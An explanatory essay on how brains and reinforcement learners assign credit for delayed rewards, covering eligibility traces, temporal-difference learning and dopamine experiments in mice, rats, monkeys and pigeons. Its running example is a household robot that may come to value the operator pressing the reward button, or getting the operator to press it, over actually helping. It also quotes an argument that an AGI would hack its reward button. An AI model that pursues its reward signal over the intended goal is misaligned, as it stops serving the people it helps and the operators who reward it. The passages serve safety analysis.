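The durations are estimates by Gerstner and colleagues, some based on only two or three delays. They leave little doubt that synapses can hold a trace for seconds, but they don't show that the brain relies on traces alone. The same review mentions other ways to connect events a few seconds apart, such as neurons that keep firing.

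Gerstner and colleagues also speculate that traces may fade more slowly in higher areas of the cortex, which would help those areas link abstract, slowly changing concepts. This could change the order of credit. If "the person is being helped" (H) were abstract enough to have a λ of 0.9, and the sight of a smile (S) had a λ of 0.5, H would gain 0.405 from the first reward and S only 0.25, although S came later. B would still gain 0.5, because its trace has had no time to fade. "The operator approves of me" is also abstract, so a slow trace would keep it open to credit just as well.

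### Traces that peak after a delay

A trace could also start low and rise before it fades. *A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning* (Shindou, Shindou and colleagues, 2018) reports such a trace in slices from another part of the mouse striatum. The researchers paired a single incoming signal with three spikes in the receiving neuron, starting 10 milliseconds later, and repeated this 60 times at ten-second intervals. Without added dopamine, this weakened the connection by about 32 per cent in neurons of the type that Yagishita and colleagues had studied.

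The researchers then used flashes of ultraviolet light to release dopamine at chosen moments. Dopamine strengthened connections that had been active two seconds before, but not those active earlier or later. They also found signs that a particular kind of glutamate receptor appeared at the synapse for two to four seconds after the pairing, which might form part of the trace.

This fits poorly with the 2014 results, in which dopamine worked best during or just after the pairing. The thesis reports clear growth when the dopamine began right as the pairing ended, so Shindou and colleagues overstate the conflict when they describe the earlier study as having found no strengthening once the glutamate signals had stopped. Still, the most effective dopamine timings in the two studies are more than a second apart. The experiments used different parts of the striatum and different ways of releasing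 dopamine, and one paired the neurons for a full second and the other for a few hundredths of a second. Any of these might explain the gap.

Which result is typical matters a great deal for the robot, because H ends two seconds before the reward. If the trace fades over a second, most of the credit goes to the button, but if it peaks at two seconds, most of it goes to helping.

The cerebellum, which helps to correct movements, is a clearer case. Suvrathan and colleagues reported in 2016 that connections in one of its regions change most when the error signal arrives about 120 milliseconds after the activity to be corrected. Signals about eye-movement errors take roughly that long to reach this region, so they correct the activity that caused the error rather than the activity under way when they arrive.

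Taste aversion seems to extend the same principle to hours. Byrnes says nausea creates an aversion to tastes from a few hours earlier, but not from a few seconds or days earlier. He thinks this is because poisonous food takes about that long to make an animal ill. For the mechanism, he cites a 2015 paper by Adaikkan and Rosenblum on the insular cortex, where neurons represent tastes. After these neurons fire, molecular changes keep them in a special state for several hours. Byrnes changes his rule for this case so that credit goes to the neurons in that state when the nausea comes, rather than to whatever is active then.

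A state can last for hours without peaking hours later. A trace that only faded, very slowly, would also link lunch to nausea in the afternoon, but it would produce at least as strong an aversion to something the animal tasted a minute before it felt sick. To tell a delayed peak from a slow fade, an experimenter would have to do more than show that the state exists. They would have to vary the delay and see whether very short delays produce a weaker aversion.

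Either way, the flag can mark something that didn't cause the outcome. One of Byrnes's readers had a brother who liked mushrooms as a child, until the family ate some at a restaurant and then drove home along winding mountain roads. He got carsick and hated mushrooms from then on.

Mistakes like this are tolerable, and a long trace works for tastes, because an animal tastes only a few things in an afternoon and its brain assigns little blame to sights and sounds. A trace that lasted an hour would be useless for thoughts in general. If attention shifts ten times a second, as Byrnes supposes, a person has up to 36,000 thoughts in an hour, and the brain would spread credit for a reward over all of them.

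### Tuning the trace to a known delay

Could a designer copy the cerebellum? Suppose the reward always arrives two seconds after the robot finishes something good. The program could store the robot's recent thoughts and credit only the one from two steps back:

Δvᵢ = α · δ(t) · xᵢ(t − 2)

B is active at step t, S at t − 1 and H at t − 2. The first reward therefore gives H a gain of 0.5 and gives B and S none. A steadily fading trace cannot produce this pattern.

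A problem appears with the second reward. The prediction error compares the reward with what the robot expected just before it, which depends on the value of B. B never gains value under this rule, so the reward is completely unexpected every time. H therefore gains another 0.5 with each reward, and its value rises without limit.

To stop this, the designer has to change the error as well and compare the reward with the value that H had two seconds earlier:

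δ = r(t) − V(t − 2)

Now the second reward produces an error of 0.5 and a gain of 0.25, and the value of H settles at 1. The credit and the prediction must refer to the same moment.

A human operator won't keep to two seconds exactly. If the reward is a second late, the credit goes to the smile, and if it is a second early, to whatever the robot was thinking before it began to help, which might well be "an old man is struggling to get up". A robot that learned to value that thought could be worse than one that valued the button.

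The designer could make small timing errors matter less by broadening the peak, for example by letting one fading trace feed into another. If both keep 60 per cent of their strength each second, the second trace of a concept is 0 while the concept is active, 1 a second later, 1.2 after two seconds and 1.08 after three. But a wider peak also gives credit to more neighbouring thoughts. B would still get nothing from the first reward, while H would get 55 per cent of the credit and S the other 45.

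Tuning would work best where the delay is more consistent than a person's reactions, as when a program takes exactly two seconds to analyse a video of the robot and compute the reward. The cerebellum's delay is also consistent, because it depends on the speed of nerve signals. Even with a consistent delay, everything active two seconds earlier gets credit. If the robot was also thinking "the camera is on me" while it steadied the old man, that thought gains value along with the thought of helping him.

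## How value passes to thoughts that come before the reward

Even if the robot's traces vanished the moment each thought ended, helping could still gain value. The first reward would add value only to the button. Once the button had some value, the smile that leads to it could gain value, and then helping could too. This is called bootstrapping, in which the learner updates the value of one thought from the learned value of the next without waiting for the reward.

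The error that drives it is the same prediction error as before, now with the discount factor:

δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

"Now" is the thought that is ending and "next" is the one replacing it. Researchers call δ the temporal-difference error because it compares predictions from two successive moments. Suppose the robot predicts a future reward of 0.4 while it steadies the old man and 0.7 when he smiles. If it has received no reward yet and γ is 1, the error is 0.3, so the robot raises the value of helping.

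Older theories of learning had no such comparison. Bech and colleagues describe a formula that Bush and Mosteller proposed and the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning made famous:

A ← A + α(r − A)

A is the strength of an association and r is the reward on a given trial. The formula computes a running average of past rewards. Because it treats a trial as a single event, it can't explain second-order conditioning, in which an animal that has learned that a tone predicts food also comes to respond to a light that predicts the tone. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto solved this by dividing the trial into moments and having the learner predict future reward at each one.

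Bootstrapping moves value around but doesn't create it. If every reward is zero and every value starts at zero, every error is zero too. Byrnes makes a similar point in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* about MuZero, a program that learns to play games by planning with a learned model. He writes that if its reward function always returned zero, its outputs would stay random forever.

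### From the button back to helping

Suppose again that the robot thinks H (help), S (smile) and B (button) in turn, and gets a reward of 1 as B ends. The learning rate is 0.5, γ is 1 and each thought has its own value, which starts at zero. The table compares a robot with no lasting traces to one whose traces fade slowly.

| Rewards so far | B, λ = 0 | S, λ = 0 | H, λ = 0 | B, λ = 0.9 | S, λ = 0.9 | H, λ = 0.9 |
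|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With λ at 0, the thought of the operator reaching for the button already has a value of 0.5 on the second occasion, while the smile before it has none. The error is 0.5, so the smile gains 0.25. Helping gains nothing this time because the smile still had no value when it appeared. On the third occasion the smile has a value of 0.25, so helping gains 0.125.

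Both robots end up with the same values. Learning stops when no errors remain, which requires

V(B) = 1, V(S) = γ · V(B), V(H) = γ · V(S)

These equations don't contain λ, the trace decay. It sets how the program divides an error among recent thoughts, so it has no effect once every error is zero. For any λ, all three values settle at 1 when γ is 1. When γ is 0.9, they settle at 1 for the button, 0.9 for the smile and 0.81 for helping.

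As long as each thought has its own value and the robot repeats the sequence often enough, the length of the trace affects the speed and order of learning but not the result. If the reward comes only some of the time, the errors average to zero instead of disappearing, so the learning rate has to shrink for the values to settle.

The result may disappoint the designer, because helping can at most become as valuable as B, the sight of a hand reaching for the button, and any discounting makes it less valuable. The value of helping also depends on what usually follows it. Suppose the old man smiles every time the robot helps him, but the operator notices only half of the robot's good deeds. B still leads to a reward whenever it occurs, so its value stays at 1. With γ at 1, the smile and helping settle at about 0.5, so the robot would rather see a hand reaching for the button than help anybody.

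### When the length of the trace changes the outcome

After ten rewards the two robots are nearly identical, but after three, helping has a value of 0.80 in one and 0.125 in the other. If the programmers stop the learning after three rewards, the difference becomes permanent. The difference also matters for rare events. A household robot may steady an old man every day but might pull somebody out of a fire only once, and with λ at 0, a single reward would leave the rescue itself without value.

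Even after unlimited practice, λ can affect the values that thoughts end up with if the thoughts share concepts. In Byrnes's account they do, so changing the value of "the kitchen" changes the value of every thought that includes the kitchen.

In an extreme case, the assessor receives just one concept, "the operator is watching", whose activity is 0.5 while the robot helps and 1 while the operator reaches for the button. If we leave out the smile and set γ to 1, both thoughts lead to a reward of 1, so ideally each would have a value of 1. But the robot has only one number to adjust, v, so the second thought will always have twice the value of the first.

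When helping gives way to the button, the error is v − 0.5v, or 0.5v, and the concept's trace is 0.5. When the reward arrives, the error is 1 − v and the trace is 1 + 0.5λ. With a small learning rate, v stops changing when these two contributions cancel:

0.25v + (1 + 0.5λ)(1 − v) = 0

With λ at 0, v settles at 1.33, which gives helping a value of 0.67 and the button a value of 1.33. With λ at 1, v settles at 1.2, and the values are 0.6 for helping and 1.2 for the button. More practice won't make the values at the two λ settings match.

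John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 1997 how far such a solution can be from the best one, in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*. Their result covers learners that add up the values of fixed features, as the robot adds up the values of its concepts, and that learn from the situations their own behaviour leads to. Any set of concepts allows some smallest possible error in the values, averaged over situations according to how often they occur. The learner's final error is at most that smallest error multiplied by

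(1 − λγ) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, the multiplier is 10 when λ is 0, 1.9 when λ is 0.9, and 1 when λ is 1. The multiplier sets only an upper limit on the error, so the actual error may be much smaller. If the concepts can represent the right values exactly, the smallest possible error is zero, so the bound is zero for every λ.

A rich world-model may well come close to that. But the theorem assumes that the concepts stay fixed, and a brain-like AGI would keep forming new ones. The theorem is also about how accurately the learner predicts reward, while the designer wants to know which concept carries the value. Two learners can predict reward equally well while valuing different things.

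### Dopamine moves from the reward to the cue

The activity of dopamine neurons closely resembles the temporal-difference error. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague made this comparison in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), using recordings from monkeys. An unexpected drop of juice set off a burst of activity. After a monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the cue set off the burst and the juice no longer did. If the juice didn't arrive, activity dropped below its usual level at the time the juice was due.

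The formula gives the same pattern. An unpredictable cue raises the expected reward from roughly 0 to 1, so the error is about 1. When the juice comes, the reward of 1 matches the expected reward, so the error is 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is −1.

In their review, Bech and colleagues note that when a cue predicts reward only some of the time, both the cue and the reward cause bursts below full strength. They add that in mice, unlike monkeys, dopamine neurons usually still respond a little to a reward that the cue fully predicts. They suggest this may be because mice are worse at estimating time or had less training.

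Experiments in mice also provide evidence of how the brain performs the subtraction. Researchers in Naoshige Uchida's laboratory made particular types of neuron sensitive to light, so that they could tell which type they were recording. Inhibitory neurons next to the dopamine neurons tracked the expected reward and reacted little when the reward arrived or failed to arrive. When researchers controlled these inhibitory neurons with light, they found that the neurons subtract the expected reward from the dopamine response.

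Comparing animals before and after training doesn't reveal how the burst gets from the reward to the cue. The robot shows what to look for. These are its prediction errors on the third occasion, if helping comes up unpredictably and the thought before it has no value:

| Moment | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping begins | 0 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| The smile | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| The operator reaches for the button | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
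| The reward | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The prediction error moves backwards from the reward one thought at a time when there are no lasting eligibility traces. Long traces make the error appear at the start of the sequence almost immediately and shrink at the reward, with little error at the thoughts in between.

For years, experimenters mostly saw the dopamine response jump straight from the reward to the cue. In *Dopamine Cells Respond to Predicted Events during Classical Conditioning* (2005), Wei-Xing Pan and colleagues recorded from awake rats and found that, early in training, dopamine neurons that had begun to respond to a cue still responded to the reward. They could reproduce this in simulations only with long-lasting eligibility traces and a low learning rate.

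In *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses mirrors the progression of temporal difference error in machine learning* (2022), Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues studied mice learning that a cue predicted a later reward. Over many trials, the dopamine response moved gradually from the time of the reward back towards the time of the cue. They saw this in both the activity of dopamine neurons and dopamine release in the ventral striatum.

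The two findings may be compatible. With an intermediate λ, as in the middle column, the response at the cue grows while some of the response is still moving back toward it. But λ would be hard to calculate from such recordings, because an animal that keeps "water is coming" in mind throughout the delay could learn just as fast without a trace. In a rival account, dopamine helps animals work out in retrospect what caused a reward and doesn't signal prediction errors at all.

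### Thoughts that last until the reward

Passing value back one thought at a time is slow. Byrnes supposes that the brain's assessors predict about 0.3 seconds ahead. If value moved back by one 0.3-second step with each repetition, a person would need to take roughly ten million holidays before the reward could make planning one a month ahead attractive.

He doesn't think people learn this way, and explains why in *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, a post from his introductory series that he revised in July 2024. Suppose he is downstairs, feels cold and decides to fetch a cosy sweater. Walking upstairs takes 30 seconds, or 100 time steps of 0.3 seconds, and everything he sees changes on the way. But the idea "I'm on my way to put on a sweater" stays active from the moment he thinks of it until he pulls the sweater on and feels the pleasure, so it gains value in one step. The next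 time he has the idea, it is already attractive at the bottom of the stairs.

This works well for a learner that keeps its purpose in mind. If the robot keeps thinking "I'm helping him" until the reward arrives, that thought can gain value without a trace or bootstrapping. But the thought "I'm getting the operator to press the button" can last just as long and gain value just as quickly.

Passing value back can also go wrong when something interrupts. Byrnes imagines doing mathematics homework and wondering whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation. A fifth of a second later, his phone alarm reminds him of an appointment. Under the usual formula, a pleasant appointment would make taking the square root more attractive and an unpleasant one less, though neither is related to the equation. As with daydreams, he suggests that the brain briefly sets the learning rate to zero,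 so the value of the current thought can change without affecting the thought before it. The robot would face many such interruptions, and a doorbell that rings while it is helping shouldn't change the value of helping.

### The next reward or the sum of all rewards

Textbooks define value as the expected sum of future rewards. Byrnes thinks the brain does something closer to predicting the next reward, whenever it comes.

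He explains the difference with a circuit that controls digestive enzymes. An assessor guesses how much enzyme the body will need. Most of the time, the steering part of the brain has no evidence of its own and accepts the guess, which then also serves as the right answer for the assessor's guess a moment earlier. When food arrives and there is too little enzyme, the steering part overrides the guess and supplies a correct value. Applied to reward, with no discounting, this gives two cases:

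δ = R − V(now), when the steering part supplies a value R

δ = V(next) − V(now), when it doesn't

In the textbook version, the learner adds the two sources together:

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

The two versions give the same values when the only reward comes at the end. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaGo, the Go program, which receives +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of the game. The robot's three thoughts all settle at a value of 1 under either version.

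They disagree if a reward comes partway through. Suppose the designer adds a small reward of 0.3 as the smile ends, before the operator reaches for the button.

| What value predicts | Helping | Smile | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of future rewards | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Next reward | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

The extra reward makes helping more attractive if value is a sum of rewards, but if value is the next reward, it lowers the value of helping from 1 to 0.3 because it comes before the larger reward. The designer might avoid this drop by choosing R more carefully, since Byrnes says R should reflect future prospects as well as present circumstances.

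With a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.3-second step, a reward 30 seconds away adds 37 per cent of its size to a thought's value, and one ten minutes away adds about two billionths. Byrnes's version has no discounting, so a thought ten minutes before the next reward can have as much value as one immediately before it.

Byrnes's main evidence is that when he stubs his toe, he doesn't remember 40 seconds of pain as twice as bad as 20 seconds. Five minutes later, he couldn't say which was which. This is weak support, because it concerns memory, and someone choosing in advance would probably prefer the shorter pain. Byrnes concedes that a more complicated reward function could make the summing version behave the same way. He expects that neither version is exactly right and doesn't think the choice matters much to his overall theory.

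### When a means gains value of its own

When Byrnes first got a smartphone, he sometimes took it out to check Twitter. Taking it out had no appeal in itself, but he liked the whole thought of taking it out and checking Twitter. After a while, he found himself reaching into his pocket without knowing why. He concluded that the reaching had gained value of its own.

He told this story in an early version of his series but deleted the passage in January 2026, commenting that everything in it was wrong, confused or redundant, without specifying which applied to the phone. The story still illustrates what the learning rule can do, and animal trainers use the same process to give value to the sound of a clicker.

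*Self-dialogue*, which Byrnes wrote as an argument between an optimist and a pessimist, includes a story that suggests the opposite. The pessimist imagines a machine that hands out a delicious cookie whenever something random happens, such as a wispy cloud passing overhead. He says that people who used it would come to want the cookies rather than the clouds, and that if they could safely hack the machine to get cookies, they would forget about the clouds. The pessimist expects an AGI to treat its reward button the same way. The optimist replies that large language models trained on human feedback don't seem to behave like this.

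The learning rule can produce both outcomes, depending on how strongly the learner thinks of the end while it is busy with the means. Suppose the end has a value of 1 and its activity during the means is a. The error between them disappears when

V(means alone) = γ − a

| Activity of the end during the means | Value of the means, γ = 1 | Value of the means, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
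| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The bottom row describes someone who sees the cloud and immediately thinks of the cookie. The thought of the cookie already accounts for the expected reward, so seeing the cloud gains no value, and with discounting, the wait makes it slightly unpleasant. Someone who reaches for a phone while barely thinking of Twitter is closer to the top row, and reaching for the phone gains value.

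A means can have as much value as the end it serves, or more. Discounting, unreliable results and thinking ahead all tend to give the means less value than the end, but without them the two values are equal. If value is a sum of rewards, a means that leads to several rewards can have more value than any one of its ends. In the example with the extra reward for smiles, helping had a value of 1.3, while the button had a value of 1.

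A means can also keep its value for a while after the end has gone. Suppose helping, the smile and the button all have a value of 1, and the operator then leaves for good. With λ at 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, the first unrewarded occasion lowers the smile's value to 0.5 but leaves helping at 1, because the smile still had its full value when it appeared. After four unrewarded occasions, the value of helping has fallen to 0.31.

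The equation implies that the designer will find it harder to make a more intelligent robot value helping. A simple robot that doesn't anticipate the button will come to value helping in itself, but a robot with a better world-model will think of the button while it is still steadying the old man. The more vividly it does so, the less value helping will gain.

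## Which actions and cues gain value in animal experiments with timed rewards

An experimenter can control when a mouse gets a reward and then measure which actions it does more often, although the mouse can't report which of its thoughts have gained value. Food rewards are hard to time precisely because the animal has to notice the food, walk over to it and swallow it, and by then it has done several other things that the reward might reinforce.

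Stimulating dopamine neurons with light avoids most of this delay. Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, put a light-sensitive protein into the dopamine neurons of mice, so that blue light from an optical fibre made the neurons fire. Whenever a mouse poked its nose into a particular one of two holes, a pulse of light followed 100 milliseconds later. The pulse lasted 200 milliseconds, about as long as the neurons' natural response to a surprising reward, and the mouse got no food or water. All four mice whose neurons had taken up plenty of the protein began to poke that hole more often, and continued to for the first few days after the pulses stopped. Eleven mice with little or none of the protein showed no clear change.

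In an earlier experiment, Adamantidis and others found that longer stimulation wasn't enough by itself. Kim and colleagues suggest that disappointment may have hidden a modest effect, because those mice had just stopped getting food for the same response.

### Crediting one movement among many

Tang and colleagues let mice wander around a plain grey box with no hole. Each mouse wore a wireless motion sensor, and a program sorted everything the mouse did into about 35 recurring movements. The experimenters chose one of these as the target. From then on, a computer stimulated the mouse's dopamine neurons for 0.6 seconds each time the mouse made the target movement, anywhere in the box. Fifteen mice had the light-sensitive protein and ten controls did not.

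The target became more frequent after only 10 to 15 stimulations. So did movements that resembled it, while very different ones became rarer. As training went on over three days, many of the lookalikes faded again and the target came to dominate. The controls showed no such change. (Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, changed the stated length of the second and third sessions from 90 minutes to 60, which doesn't affect these findings.)

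The computer mistook a lookalike for the target about once in 98,000 stimulations, far too rarely to explain why the lookalikes became more common. Tang and colleagues point out that similar movements involve overlapping groups of neurons in the striatum, so dopamine that strengthens the connections behind one movement may partly strengthen those behind a similar one.

Timing mattered as well as similarity. The researchers examined when each transition from one movement to the next had tended to occur before training began. Transitions that usually came during the 1.2 seconds before the target, or at the moment when stimulation would later arrive, became more frequent early in training, but those that usually came afterwards did not. A trace lasting about a second, like the one Yagishita and colleagues found in slices of striatum, would produce this pattern in a living animal.

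Credit presumably narrowed to the target movement because the mice also made the other movements when no dopamine followed. The same process could correct some of the household robot's mistakes, but it would never take credit away from the button, because the operator reaches for it before every reward.

Thirteen of the mice then got a second target, chosen to be quite unlike the first. They learned it similarly, and the first target fell back to its original frequency. The dopamine had to follow the movement, since random stimulation at the same average rate didn't keep the new movement going.

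### Two movements with a gap between them

In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the computer stimulated the dopamine neurons only when a mouse had made one target movement and then a second, different one. Any amount of time could pass between the two, and the mouse could do other things in between. This is closer to the robot's situation, where helping comes first and the button comes just before the reward.

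Fourteen of 15 mice learned to produce the pair regularly. How quickly they learned depended on how close together in time they made the two movements before training. Mice with a short gap learned fast, and both movements became more frequent relative to similar ones at the same time. In the slower half, the second movement showed this increase before the first did. These mice tended to improve suddenly, in sessions when the typical gap dropped below 2 to 4 seconds. Neither the similarity of the two movements nor their original frequency explained the difference in learning speed.

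The gap between the two movements shrank during training. As the second movement became more common, the first was more likely to occur within a few seconds of it by chance. Tang and colleagues think dopamine could then reinforce the first movement while some trace of it remained.

Bootstrapping could produce the same order of learning. In a slow mouse, the movement just before the second target was usually unrelated, so bootstrapping would also have been delayed until the gap closed. The experiment shows that the latest action gets credit first, but not which mechanism passes credit to earlier actions.

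It also doesn't show what the mice were thinking. A mouse that turns left more often may have come to like the idea of turning left, or a feeling in its neck, or it may have formed a habit that involves no idea. Byrnes's account would predict more left turns in the first case, but theories that don't involve thoughts would also predict more left turns. Experimenters can reward something closer to a thought by tying the reward directly to patterns of brain activity.

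If concepts behave like movements, credit for an idea will at first spread to ideas that use some of the same neurons. "The person is being helped" might share neurons with "the person is being obeyed". The mice learned to tell the target movement from similar ones because only the target brought a reward. To learn the difference between helping and obeying, the robot would need to meet people who ask for things that are bad for them, and an operator would have to withhold the reward when it obeys.

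### Pigeons that got food for nothing

Early in training, Tang's mice repeated some movements only because dopamine had followed soon after. B. F. Skinner thought such accidents could create whole rituals. In a 1948 paper on "superstition" in pigeons, he described giving hungry birds food at regular intervals, such as every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Six of his eight pigeons developed a distinctive routine. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage.

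Skinner proposed that a bird that happens to be turning when food arrives will turn more often, which makes it more likely to be turning the next time food arrives. On this view, the pigeon's learning rule works normally. It credits the food to whatever was happening at the time, and the experiment provides no evidence that this is wrong.

John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in a 1971 paper, recording what each bird did from second to second. Activities such as turning mostly occurred early in the interval between feedings, and the birds pecked as the next feeding approached. In the first sessions, however, they mostly had their heads in the feeder when food arrived. If food had strengthened whatever the birds happened to be doing when it came, this should have remained their most common behaviour at that point.

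Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that a pigeon that expects food shows feeding behaviour, such as pecking, whether or not food has ever rewarded that behaviour. The bird learns from the timing of reward when to expect food, but the timing doesn't determine which action it performs. In Byrnes's terms, the steering part of the brain may supply the peck. An animal may regularly do something just before a reward without having learned to value it, so it is risky to infer value from behaviour.

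Tang's experiment suggests that accidental credit occurs, at least during the first few rewards. It is much less certain whether accidental credit can sustain a ritual for long.

### Rewards that come late

Most rewards in daily life come well after the action that earned them. In 1948, G. Robert Grice measured how such delays affect learning in rats. The rats chose between a black path and a white one, and the right choice brought food 0 to 10 seconds later. Learning slowed steeply as the delay grew. The rats needed a few dozen trials when the food came at once, but several hundred when it came five seconds later. With a ten-second delay, some rats had still not learned after more than a thousand trials.

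Grice could make a five-second delay easier. It helped if the rats always ate in a box of the same colour as the correct path, so that the colour itself was linked with food. This looks like bootstrapping, because a colour that already has value can reward the choice immediately. It also helped if the two paths made the rats move in different ways, perhaps because the feel of the movement lingered. (A brief light or noise straight after the choice can help too, an effect known as marking.)

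Other experiments found learning over much longer delays. In 1990 Kennon Lattal and Suzanne Gleeson found that pigeons and rats learned to peck a key or press a lever even when food came 30 seconds later. The animals had not been trained to peck or press beforehand, and no light or sound filled the delay. In 1992 Anthony Dickinson and two colleagues reported that rats learned to press a lever with delays of up to 32 seconds, but found little sign of learning at 64. Rats learned better at long delays if they had first spent time in the chamber without a working lever or food.

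A trace with a time constant of one second can't explain this by itself, because after 30 seconds it would have less than a trillionth of its strength left. A chain of bootstrapped values might span the delay, but it would be unreliable because the animals were free to do different things during each delay.

The tasks also differed in how many actions and cues the rat could credit for the reward. Grice's rats ran down a path on every trial and had to work out which of two similar choices had mattered. A rat in a bare chamber has little to credit except the lever and the chamber. If it has already learned that the chamber alone produces nothing, it has even less to credit besides the lever. This would explain why spending time in the chamber beforehand helped.

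### Seconds or proportions?

Perhaps the length of the delay in seconds is the wrong thing to measure. Charles Gallistel and John Gibbon argued in 2000 that animals learn about a cue at a speed that depends on a ratio. A simple form of their rule is

rewards needed = k · T / C

where T is the delay from the cue to the reward, C is the average time from one reward to the next, and k is a constant. Under this rule, a 10-second delay with rewards 100 seconds apart is exactly as easy as a one-minute delay with rewards ten minutes apart. Much of the evidence came from pigeons learning that a lit key predicted food. The pigeons also seemed to need about the same number of rewards whether food followed every light or only some of them.

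Ordinary temporal-difference learning has no such rule. Its discount factor and trace decay are fixed for each time step, so a longer delay weakens learning however rare the rewards are. Some recordings of dopamine neurons fit this well. Fiorillo and others trained monkeys with delays of 1 to 16 seconds between a cue and water. *Time representation in reinforcement learning models of the basal ganglia* describes how longer delays produced a smaller response to the cue and a larger one to the water. A temporal-difference model whose representation of time became less precise as the delay went on reproduced this pattern. But a theory based on ratios would also predict weaker learning, unless the time between rewards had grown in proportion to the delay.

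In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and others proposed a more radical alternative, in which the brain looks back from each reward for its possible causes. In their model, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), dopamine signals whether something is a cause of reward, as *Learning temporal relationships between symbols with Laplace Neural Manifolds* (2023) summarises it.

Looking back gives different answers from looking forward. Suppose the robot's operator comes into the kitchen 100 times in a week and gives ten rewards there, and the robot gets no rewards anywhere else. Looking back, the operator was in the kitchen at 100 per cent of the rewards. Looking forward, only 10 per cent of his visits led to one. The learner can convert the first figure into the second with Bayes' rule, a standard formula for reversing a conditional probability:

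P(reward given visit) = P(visit given reward) × P(reward) / P(visit)

Here that is 1 × 10/100, or 0.1. The learner needs the forward figure to decide what to do, but according to this theory it stores the backward figure and updates it only when a reward arrives.

The learner continuously tracks the ratio P(reward) / P(visit), and it should base both parts of the formula on the same stretch of the past. If rewards are rare, each stretch contains few of them, so each reward must change the stored figure by more. This predicts that the learning rate per reward is proportional to the time between rewards.

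Suppose, with invented numbers, that the learning rate is 0.01 when rewards come once a minute. The table shows learning after an hour as a share of its final level.

| Learning rate | 60 rewards in an hour | 6 rewards in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.01 | 45% | 6% |
| Proportional to the time between rewards | 45% | 47% |

### Ten times fewer rewards

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. Thirsty mice heard a short tone and got a drop of sugar water just over a second after it began. One group of 19 mice then waited about a minute for the next tone, and another group of 19 waited ten minutes. Both groups trained for about an hour a day, so the first got 50 rewards a day and the second got six.

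The experimenters judged that a mouse had learned when it began to lick after the tone, before the sugar water came. The first group took an average of 94 rewards to learn, excluding two mice that never did, and the second group took 8.8. Both groups needed roughly an hour and a half of training, so nine out of ten rewards in the first group had apparently made no difference.

Groups with gaps of 30 and 300 seconds followed the same rule, needing 176 and 16.7 rewards respectively to learn. Dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many rewards when the gap was ten times longer. The rule did not hold when the gap reached an hour. Those mice still learned very fast, but they took 3.6 rewards instead of the expected 1.3.

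Burke and colleagues tested whether mice given six widely spaced rewards a day learned faster because they had less chance to get full or bored, and more nights of sleep per reward. They gave another group six rewards a day, a minute apart, and these mice learned as slowly as the mice that got 50 a day. Keeping mice in the apparatus for 55 minutes after the last of six closely spaced rewards didn't speed up learning either. That result counts against the idea that long gaps help by teaching the mouse to expect nothing from the apparatus.

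Another group of mice got chocolate milk twice during each ten-minute gap. If learning depended on the gap between rewards of any kind, these mice should have needed about 27 drops of sugar water, but they learned after 12. They seem to have tracked the two drinks largely separately.

Burke and colleagues then left the tones a minute apart and gave sugar water after only half of them. The mice learned after 45 rewards, about half the usual number. This contradicts ordinary temporal-difference learning and also Gallistel and Gibbon's ratio rule, by which leaving out rewards shouldn't reduce the number an animal needs. Although each reward counted for more, the habit was weaker. The mice with half the rewards ended up licking less than half as much as the others, and two of the ten never learned to lick at all.

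Burke and colleagues compared several models using a score that combines accuracy with a penalty for complexity, where lower is better. ANCCR scored 347 and a standard kind of temporal-difference model scored 446. A temporal-difference model whose learning rate they had tied to the time between rewards came much closer, at 353, though it still needed somewhat more training time when the gaps between rewards were long. They consider this change ad hoc because nothing in temporal-difference learning explains why the learning rate should depend on the gap. That criticism is fair, though the change takes only one line of code.

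In the mice that got half the rewards, the dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded tones, and the dip after a missing reward appeared after 107. In temporal-difference learning, both depend on the tone's value, so they should develop together. But a temporal-difference learner that learned that a reward was coming before it learned exactly when might show the same gap, so this result rules out some models but not all.

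These experiments show that the time between rewards affects how much animals learn from each reward. They don't show that longer gaps let credit reach further back in time, because none of them varied the delay between the tone and the sugar water. ANCCR does predict this effect, since its memory trace, according to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, fades at a rate that depends on the interval between rewards.

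There is some evidence that the brain adjusts its time scale in this way. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, mice ran down a virtual hallway to reach sugar water, and the researchers changed only the length of the wait between runs. With short waits, dopamine rose gradually as the mice approached the end. With long waits, it didn't rise gradually, but it responded more strongly when the hallway appeared. However, this change in dopamine doesn't measure how far back credit goes.

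### Rewards that arrive without the cue

The best experiment on the other side tested the effect of extra rewards. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) taught mice that one smell, odour A, led to water 75 per cent of the time. They then divided the mice into three groups. The first continued as before. The second also got water on trials that had no smell, and the third got the same extra water but always after a new smell, odour C.

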